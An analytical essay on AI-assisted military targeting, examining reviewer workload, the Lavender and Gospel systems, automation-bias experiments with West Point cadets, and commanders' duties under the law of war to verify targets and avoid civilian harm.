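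People may cope better than this suggests. The Army Research Institute funded a series of experiments that combined large volumes of data with time pressure. ScienceBlog reports that participants under time pressure made fewer errors than the researchers had expected. The researchers identified nine biases that can cause errors when people handle a lot of information. Participants who had learned to recognise the conditions that produce these biases were better at spotting possible false alarms, so training probably helps.

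More recently, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) studied whether software can direct attention without removing data. In *Eyes on the Mission*, 25 volunteers, mostly students with military training, each worked in a simulated command centre with three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display to protect a convoy. Simulated drone operators searched the route for missile sites while the participant moved the convoy, reassigned drones and watched for late air strikes. During each run, the experimenters called the participant away twice to do another task.

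An eye tracker followed each participant's gaze through two runs, one with ordinary screens and one with added cues. In the run with cues, the software showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box only if the participant had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds.

Scores, which combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the late strikes reported, were higher on average with these cues. But the difference appeared only among participants who did the run without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both runs. A plausible explanation is that practice and the cues each helped by a similar amount. Participants who had the cues in their second run got both benefits in that run, while the others got one benefit in each. The cues made no significant difference to how soon participants made their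 first decision after an interruption.

This is modest evidence that an interface can help people notice what they would have missed. The participants' average age was 22. Eighty-eight per cent said they had not noticed the cues, which makes it harder to explain why the cues worked. The simulator also had information about which changes mattered, and a headquarters with that information would need little help.

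### Two failures with different causes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had tracked the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the ship fired on the airliner about seven minutes after it took off. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack may have led the crew to distort what they read.

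The correct altitude was available on a console. Removing other data might have helped a little, but the crew's main problem was misreading a number under pressure. The display showed altitude without a trend, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts suggest instead that the system had reassigned the airliner's track number, and the crew read out data for a different aircraft that really was descending. If they are right, the case also involved an error in combining data.

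The Uruzgan strike in Afghanistan fits the definition of overload much better. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. A drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for hours and described them to troops on the ground. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported children in the group. The drone crew was also handling radio calls and dozens of typed messages, and the ground commander never received a clear warning. Military officials later told The New York Times that information overload was to blame.

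The Army's investigation was harsher, criticising the crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting. A transcript shows crew members doubting the reports of children, so they had seen at least some of the contrary evidence and discounted it. Overload probably made those reports easier to set aside, because new messages kept arriving.

The two cases call for different fixes. A display that showed the word "climbing" might have saved the airliner. In Uruzgan, software could have kept "children reported" at the top of every screen until someone resolved it. But software that ranked messages by their relevance to finding weapons might also have pushed that report out of sight.

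### How many reviewers a day's targets need

The amount of checking a force can do depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose an adequate review of one target takes 30 minutes. A thousand targets a day then require 500 hours of work, or 21 reviewers at work around the clock. Five thousand a day, the reported capacity of Maven with language models, require 2,500 hours, or about 104 reviewers. If the force has only ten reviewers at work around the clock, each of the 5,000 targets gets less than three minutes. (With eight-hour shifts, every place at work around the clock takes three people, so 104 places mean 312 people before anyone takes a day off.)

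Real workloads will differ from this illustration. Staffs prepare many targets long before a campaign, so a force may strike far more targets on its first day than it reviews that day. Early preparation spreads the work out, but it also leaves more time for a site to change between review and attack.

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is the time available if one person makes every decision in turn. If ten people shared the work, each would have more than 14 minutes per decision. A commander can gain that extra time only by delegating, and then depends on how well the delegates check.

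Ukraine's Avengers system identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, which asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction. Checking 12,000 assets for half an hour each would require about 36 reviewers on duty at all times. However, many may need only a glance, such as a tank in an open field.

A staff could use this difference to divide its time unequally. Ten reviewers have 14,400 minutes a day between them. If they spend one minute on each of 4,500 routine targets, they can spend almost 20 minutes on each of the other 500. This is sensible if someone can tell which 500 are doubtful. Reviewers of the Minab site had little doubt that it was military, so the school would probably have been among the 4,500.

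Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, were among the witnesses who discussed the speed of verification at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing was part of the *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* inquiry by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but does not write laws. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the witnesses' central point that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

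The commission also entered into its record Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain altogether. A shortage of reviewers could not justify so broad a demand, since a force could instead hire more reviewers or attack fewer targets.

The witnesses' concern is reasonable, but it is unclear how far it applies because nobody has published how many people reviewed targets for Central Command during the war with Iran or how long they spent on each. None of the five witnesses represented Central Command or Palantir. Katrina Manson's reporting is consistent with the testimony. According to GZERO Media, she thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

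Just Security lists increased tempo and human overreliance on AI as separate risks to civilians. The distinction is useful because even a reviewer who distrusts every recommendation may have only three minutes to examine each one.

### What a clean display hides

An officer with 400 unread reports knows that she hasn't read them, which gives her a rough sense of how much she doesn't know. Software that replaces the pile with a map and a dozen icons hides the backlog, so she may feel that she has caught up even though the reports are still unread.

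A label that leaves out disagreement between sources can raise an officer's confidence. If three reports call a building a barracks and two call it a school, an officer who sees all five will want to know why the reports differ. If she sees only "barracks", she knows less but will probably feel more certain, because nothing on the screen gives her a reason to doubt it. The label is also easier to read and repeat in a briefing, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

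Maven's shared map can gather vast amounts of information and present it neatly, but the U.S. Army article *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation* warns that it can become overloaded with data without analysis and guardrails. The article recommends giving commanders a staff's interpretation along with the data, which means keeping people who have time to interpret it.

### Staged detail, flagged conflicts and limits on tempo

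One common design is staged detail, which shows a short summary first and lets the user open further layers as needed. This keeps the screen readable, but what goes in the first layer matters a great deal. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compares two ways to show uncertain information. Users understood the situation better when labels always displayed the probabilities than when they had to hover over an icon to see them. The sample was small, but the result suggests that designers should not put uncertainty in a layer that a busy officer has to open.

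Software can also flag conflicts, for instance when one record calls a building a barracks and another calls it a school. The convoy experiment tested similar cues, though they marked missed events rather than contradictory intelligence. War on the Rocks goes further and proposes an AI that continuously challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Both approaches give reviewers more to check. If one in five of 5,000 targets carried a flag and each flag took 30 minutes to resolve, the flags alone would require 21 reviewers working around the clock. Flags help only if they are selective or if a target stays off the strike list until someone resolves them.

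Limits on tempo would directly address the shortage of time, but there is little sign that anyone has tested them in targeting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. The same minimum would do very little for decision support, because an officer who waited five seconds each time could still approve 720 targets an hour. A minimum of 30 minutes would limit ten reviewers working around the clock to 480 targets a day, and commanders would have to decide which attacks were worth the time.

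According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), members of both parties introduced a House bill in July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill would regulate the evidence for a target rather than the time spent checking it. This could slow approvals and catch many machine errors, but much would depend on what counted as a source. AI did not produce the outdated database entry for the Minab school, so that entry might have satisfied the rule.

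## When human approval counts as human judgment

A rule that a person must approve every target does not specify what that person must do before approving it. Governments, engineers and campaigners use several phrases for the human role, and these phrases imply different requirements.

### The phrases and who uses them

Engineers and military officials use "human in the loop" for a process that stops until a person acts. The term describes the system's design and does not indicate whether the person thinks before acting. Usage also varies, as Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, applies "human on the loop" to people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations, while many others would call them "in the loop" if nothing can happen without their consent.

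Human approval is the formal act of accepting a recommendation. Military commands usually mean this act when they reassure the public, as Admiral Cooper did by saying that humans keep the final authority over what to attack.

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgment to vary with the situation. Campaigners for legal limits on autonomous weapons, such as the British group Article 36, more often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which some governments also use. Lushenko quotes a 2024 report in which the UK Ministry of Defence called for "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which nearly merges the two phrases.

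Lushenko explains that the American phrase emphasises a commander's ability to weigh the merits and limits of a technology, while meaningful human control concerns when and where a particular operation takes place. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and nobody has settled how to measure either.

Both phrases grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. A US-led political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closer to addressing decision support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes its provision that states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can make judgments that fit the context. Training is easier to verify than judgment, but a trained officer may still get no chance to apply what they learned.

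### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known dispute over whether human approval involved any judgment concerns two systems Israel's military used in Gaza. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings and equipment as targets, and an analyst decides whether to pass each proposal to forces in the field. Lavender reportedly lists men it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, at one point as many as 37,000.

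Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the targeting division, which uses the Gospel, went from producing about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day during the war of May 2021. A later review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found that analysts had discarded the intelligence on sites they had examined and rejected, so the Gospel's data included examples of targets but not of places that only looked like targets. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed this.

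The allegations about Lavender come from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to the passage Longreads (2024) reproduces, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. They knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

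+972 shared its accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), which quoted an officer who claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human". Another source defended the practice, arguing that a junior militant isn't worth staff time in wartime and that one accepts the machine's margin of error.

The Israeli military denies most of this. It says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also says its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal definitions.

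In a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the claim that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect" and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. They do not address the wider controversy.

Both sides' accounts could be partly true, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers skip when superiors demand more targets. Nobody has published logs showing how long reviews took, how many strikes began with a name from Lavender, or whether someone else examined the intelligence later. The error rate, which reportedly came from a sample the army checked, is also hard to interpret because the public doesn't know how the army chose the sample or what it counted as an error. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 men were on the list by mistake.

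What officers checked may matter more than how many seconds they spent checking. Lavender reportedly listed men, so confirming that a target was male would not reveal that he was a civilian who had inherited a militant's phone, however long the check took.

### Four conditions for judgment

Lushenko quotes a demanding standard from the scholar Elke Schwarz. The system should be predictable and well tested, and its user should have adequate information about the target, the system and the context, as well as a chance to intervene in time. For a person who approves recommendations, most of this standard can be reduced to four conditions: enough time, an understanding of what the recommendation is based on, some evidence from outside the system, and the power to refuse.

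Critics most often cite time as the condition for human judgment, but the testimony about Lavender suggests that time alone is an inadequate test because the amount needed depends on what the reviewer is checking. A reviewer can confirm that a target is male in twenty seconds, but needs far longer to establish whether he belongs to an armed group.

The artillery targeter in Katrina Manson's account, who repeatedly clicked "accept" with little information about why the machine had flagged each object, fails the test of understanding. It would have helped to know which sensor had produced each detection, how old it was, and what else the object might be, though the targeter did not need to know how a neural network works. Without those details, spending ten minutes on each suggestion would not have helped the targeter judge it.

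The reviewers of the Minab school site may well have had time, since staff looked at the building several times over the years, but they seem to have used no evidence independent of the database entry.

People with the authority to reject a computer's judgment can still find it hard to do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the Patriot system mistook the aircraft for incoming missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew that doubted the computer would have had to depart from that routine quickly, while believing that a missile might be about to kill them. The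 case is at the edge of decision support, because a Patriot battery can operate almost as an autonomous weapon.

Meeting these conditions does not always take long. An analyst may exercise real judgment in a few seconds if they see a tank in clear live video, know that no friendly unit is nearby, and can reject the detection with one click.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even with all four conditions in place, people may rely on a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. It causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, like an officer who approves a falsely flagged truck. It also causes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and took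 the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was current, may have made this second kind of error.

If an army tells officers to accept a list without checking it, officers who do so are following a policy, though their behaviour may look like automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Better training for the officers would not fix such a policy, because their superiors made the mistake by adopting it.

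Automation bias also tends to grow as machines improve. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, a poor system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and wary reviewers catch half of them, leaving 50. A better system makes only 20 mistakes, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch just two, leaving 18. The better system still does less harm, but human approval adds very little to its safety.

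Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. It can also kill people, for instance if an officer ignores a correct warning that a building is a school. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, saying that its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The example is doubtful because the crew seem to have misread or mixed up the system's data rather than distrusted it.

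### West Point cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with people in military training. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

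Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The experimenters also varied at random whether the advice was right. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

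The main results come from the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
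| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The predicted chances are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap. On this task, the cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the machine.

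Kahn and colleagues read the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The numbers do not support this well. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but 516 is roughly the total number of easier rounds in which cadets had an AI adviser. The advice was right in about half of those, or 258. Even if the cadets had guessed at random, only about 130 of their first answers in those 258 rounds would have been wrong, so they could not have rejected a correction 229 times. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

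The finding on automation bias is more robust, but it is unclear what caused the difference. The public scored 52 per cent in practice on a question with two possible answers, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser that has been extensively tested. The cadets could tell when the machine was wrong. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

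Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain the cadets' restraint, but say they cannot prove it. Their own model gives little support for an effect of AI training, since participants' background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public group in that they were volunteers and took the test three years later, after language models had become familiar. In addition, 72 per cent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 per cent of the public group.

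The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's and had a picture to check it against, two advantages that targeting staff often lack. An officer who sees "enemy missile launcher, high confidence" before anything else has neither, so automation bias may well be stronger in a real headquarters.

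### Two other surveys

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, which covered about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. To study how familiarity with AI affects reliance on it, they combined people's answers about their knowledge, experience and exposure into one index and compared it with how often people changed an answer after advice from an AI.

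People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching, which rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Switching on AI advice also varied with skill, from more than 25 per cent of the time among people who got every practice round wrong to 18 per cent among those with perfect practice scores.

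However, half the advice was right, so switching was not in itself a mistake. The curve shows how readily people deferred to the machine, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they were wrong to do so. It may still be a warning to armed forces that give staff access to AI after a short introduction.

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws many of its future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including precision, degree of human control and number of civilian deaths.

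On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, and international regulation raised it by about as much. The officers also trusted mixed human and machine control more than purely manual operation. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

These answers are evidence against the idea that officers routinely defer to machines. But Lushenko measured stated trust in hypothetical technologies, and he notes that his survey left out the sleeplessness and anxiety of a real crisis. An officer can sincerely oppose full autonomy and still accept the fortieth recommendation of a night shift without reading it. Together, his survey and the West Point results suggest that American officers are wary of AI in principle and that cadets resist its errors when they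 can see them. None of the three studies tested officers on long lists of targets that they could not easily check.

### Whether unexamined approval is a decision

Some critics say that a person who approves a recommendation without examining it has not made a decision at all. The argument has five steps:

1. To decide that a target should be attacked, a person must judge that attacking it is better justified than leaving it alone.
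2. That judgment requires evidence about the target that could have led to the opposite answer.
3. A person who approves a recommendation without examining it considers no such evidence.
4. That person has therefore not decided that this target should be attacked.
5. If nobody else examined the target either, no human decided to attack it.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "decision", since such approval is a decision under Holland Michel's definition, and the approver has authorised something. The more serious objection is that the approver doesn't need evidence about the particular target, because people often make sensible choices on general evidence. A patient takes a drug without reading the trials because the doctor is usually right. Likewise, an officer who knows that a system was right in 99 of 100 comparable cases has a reason to accept its next recommendation.

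But that officer has made one decision, to trust the system, and applied it to every target on the list. The decision may be a good one, but it gives the officer no way to tell the ninety-nine sound recommendations from the bad one. So the argument holds in a narrower form: unexamined approval adds no judgment about the individual target. If Lavender was wrong about one man in ten and officers accepted its names as they came, whoever approved the list for general use made the most important human decision. Kahn and colleagues' footnote, which refers to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, also suggests this.

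As defenders of current practice point out, commanders have always relied on staff whose work they cannot check. A general who approves 200 targets in one morning has not studied the folder for each, and requiring this would stop any large headquarters from functioning. The usual justification for this reliance is that someone on the staff did study each folder and can answer questions about it. An analyst can also say that a case feels wrong. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, while a single model may repeat one mistake across a thousand targets.

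The reply is stronger for narrow tasks. A commander may reasonably trust thoroughly tested software that calculates a missile's flight path, just as commanders once trusted printed firing tables. Wood and colleagues cite the philosopher Fritz, who defends deferring to decision support systems under certain conditions. Human staffs can also pass an error along without examining it, as the Minab entry shows. Whether someone examined the target, or tested the adviser on cases like it, therefore matters more than whether the adviser is a person or a program.

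### Training, explanations and confidence scores

Another reply is that training or better design can restore judgment. The West Point results offer some hope, whatever their cause, because they show that people can resist a machine's errors when they have the skill and evidence to spot them. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users evaluate an output critically and verify it independently. A system could, for example, ask an analyst to classify a building from the image before it reveals its own label. This would take longer, so the command would have to process fewer targets or employ more analysts.

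According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The reasons language models give for their answers pose a similar risk. An explanation is more useful if it points to something a reviewer can check, such as a dated image, than if it merely sounds reasonable.

Statements about a system's reliability influence some people more than others. Cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Among the matched public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as their text, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.) In the full nine-country sample,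 describing an AI as well tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, though the effect was larger among people who already trusted AI.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so following it could not have made anyone more accurate. Paying attention to such a label is sensible only if it reflects real performance, so a poorly calibrated score could do more harm among careful officers than among careless ones. Participants in the experiments also saw only a general description of the adviser's testing, whereas targeting software may show a separate score for each recommendation.

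Adding a person does not always improve a machine's output. Lushenko cites research in which humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A command could test what its reviewers add by planting false recommendations among the real ones, with safeguards to remove them before anyone fires. A reviewer who catches half of such errors has about one chance in 1,000 of missing ten in a row. Ten straight misses would therefore be strong evidence that the reviewer was approving targets without examining them, or had no way to tell sound recommendations from false ones.

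## Legal responsibility of commanders, staff and states

A commander who tests reviewers by planting false recommendations in a target list, and finds that they caught none, knows that their approval is weak evidence that a recommendation is sound. The law of war governs what the commander must do about this before the next attack. If an attack then kills civilians by mistake, criminal liability depends mainly on what particular people knew and intended, and most honest mistakes are not crimes. The state may still owe reparation for them, though victims seldom have access to a court that can order it.

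### The attacker's duties and whom they bind

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. They must still obey any of its rules that have become customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow and regard as binding.

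The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Proportionality matters only once the target is lawful, so no military advantage can justify aiming at a building that is simply a school.

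Article 57 of the Protocol also requires precautions from people who plan or decide on an attack. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

| Duty | Article of Protocol I | Does it bind states outside the Protocol? |
|---|---|---|
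| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Yes |
| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Yes |
| Feasible precautions, including verification | 57 | Very probably |
| Presuming, in case of doubt, that a school or similar building is civilian | 52 | Disputed |
| Legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare | 36 | Disputed |

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) writes that the duty to verify targets is probably customary law in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The dispute over targets whose status is in doubt has narrowed, because the Pentagon revised its law of war manual in July 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

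The words "plan or decide" in Article 57 cover staff as well as commanders. Switzerland at first accepted the article's duties only for commanders at battalion level and above, but dropped that reservation in 2005. An intelligence officer who assembles a target folder is arguably planning an attack. It is much harder to argue that an engineer who set a detector's threshold a year earlier was planning one.

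### What verification demands of a list

States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military circumstances. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a slower method of analysis would halve the number of wrong entries on a list of 1,000 people. If 20% of entries are wrong, the slower method keeps 100 civilians off the list. If 1% are wrong, it keeps five off. The same delay might therefore be required in the first case but not in the second.

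Civilian lives and lost hours have no common unit, so a staff that wants to skip a precaution can probably weigh them in a way that justifies skipping it. But a command cannot work out which precautions are feasible without knowing how often its list is wrong, so Wolf treats finding out that error rate as the first precaution.

The relevant figure is easy to confuse with another, and Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for both: the share of civilians whom software wrongly flags and the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the invented district with 200 military sites, the first was 5 per cent and the second 73 per cent, so a commander who hears only the first may think the list contains few errors.

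Verification also starts well before an officer reviews a name. Wolf divides the work into deciding who may lawfully be attacked, choosing a method for sorting people, choosing the features to sort them by, sorting them, and then finding the person. Lavender reportedly used features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. Such features are proxies for membership of an armed group and do not in themselves make anyone a lawful target. Their value depends on how closely they correlate with membership.

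In Wolf's illustration, people who match a profile completely are militants 99 per cent of the time, but only half of all militants match it completely. If the command lowers the threshold to include more of the other militants, more civilians will go on the list too. Whoever sets the threshold is making a decision about precautions, and an officer who later spends 20 seconds on each name cannot undo that decision.

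Time is the most disputed part of feasibility. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot cite lack of time as an excuse. This seems right for most planned attacks, since otherwise a commander could escape the duty to verify by setting a faster schedule. It is too strong as a universal rule, because speed sometimes has military value of its own and the law allows commanders to consider it. Unlike a crew with 40 seconds before a missile lands, a headquarters that wants 1,000 targets on the first day of a war has chosen its tempo, and would have to show what it gained by spending less time checking each one.

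### When a reasonable commander may rely on the output

Judges assess an attack from the position of the person who ordered it. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In 2003 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the test its modern form in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They were discussing proportionality, but lawyers commonly apply the same idea to mistakes about what a target is.

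The test excuses an error that a careful commander would also have made, but not a failure to consider information within reach. Relying on software, like relying on staff, is reasonable if the commander has good grounds to think the source is usually right about this kind of question, sees no sign of error in this case, and has had as much checked as the time and the stakes permit. It would normally be reasonable to trust a radar track of an incoming missile, but not a label with no second source on a building that has stood in the same place for three weeks. The ICRC similarly holds that relying on a single system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information.

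Under the US-led political declaration on military AI, commanders should use "appropriate care", which *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets as making a deliberate decision informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target and its surroundings, and the law. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, claims that Israeli commanders already have to consider the sensor data, image dates and intercepted messages behind a proposed target. This is a good standard, but the claim is about what procedure requires, and the officers who described Lavender's use said they had no such duty.

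For a building, the minimum to know is probably what kinds of source are behind the label, how old the newest evidence about the building's use is, what share of such labels have proved right in similar places, and which lists of protected sites the system searched. The commander need not know all this personally but has to make sure that someone on the staff does. A committee of lawyers reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor. In a passage Wolf quotes, the committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets.

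The same committee gave commanders a useful defence when it wrote that precautions which work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. A command could fairly rely on this if its system was well tested, but not if it had never measured the system's errors, because it would not know how often its precautions work.

Software may also raise the standard commanders are held to. If a program can compare every target with public maps in a few minutes, the check has become practicable, and a commander who omits it will find it harder to defend an attack on a school shown on those maps. Known faults may raise the standard too. After Minab, an American commander who trusted an old database entry would have much less excuse than one who did so the month before.

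The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* objects that the law of war's standard of reasonableness assumes an unrealistic decision-maker, one who is free of emotion and bias and stays in control of the technology. Automation bias makes this a serious objection. If "reasonable" means what a typical tired officer would do using the same system, overreliance becomes easier to excuse as it becomes more common. Courts would do better to ask what the command did to counter a tendency it knew about.

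### Whether decision support needs a legal review

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A decision support system is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and it is debatable whether it is a means or method of warfare.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, hold that tools like Lavender and the Gospel require legal review. Wolf calls sorting people by such features a method of warfare, but does not argue the point. However, almost any office software helps a staff fight, and a state could hardly review every spreadsheet. A sensible rule would require review of software whose output serves as grounds for attacking a particular person or place, but not of software that schedules trucks.

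Even a state that accepts this faces a difficulty that seldom arises with a bomb, because the lawfulness of decision support depends heavily on how people use it. A list that is right 27 per cent of the time may be lawful as a guide to where analysts should look, but grossly unlawful as a list of places to strike. Reviewers would therefore have to examine both the program and the procedure for using it, and repeat the review after significant changes. A review of Maven in early 2026, for example, would have covered a language model that the platform no longer uses.

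Scharf and Bazzy point out that Israel has not joined the Protocol, and they find no duty under customary law for it to conduct such reviews. The United States has not joined it either, though it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Both states must still use their systems lawfully, but no treaty requires them to check in advance whether that use would be lawful.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

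A careless attack can break the law of war without being a war crime. The Guide to Humanitarian Law cautions against confusing the two, because a commander may violate the law of war through conduct that meets none of the International Criminal Court's (ICC) definitions of war crimes. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge. Judges can convict someone of attacking civilians only if they find that the person intentionally directed the attack at civilians or a civilian object, and of launching a disproportionate attack only if they find that the person knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

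When an officer approves a strike on a school that her screen shows as a barracks, her fault depends on what she knows and what she checks. If she knows it is a school, she intends to attack a civilian object. If she has read a note that the building may have become a school, thinks this quite possible and approves the strike without checking, she is reckless, because she is aware of a serious risk and takes it without justification. If she never opens the folder that contains the note, when a careful officer would have, she is negligent. If she opens the folder, asks for a second source and finds nothing wrong, she has made a reasonable mistake.

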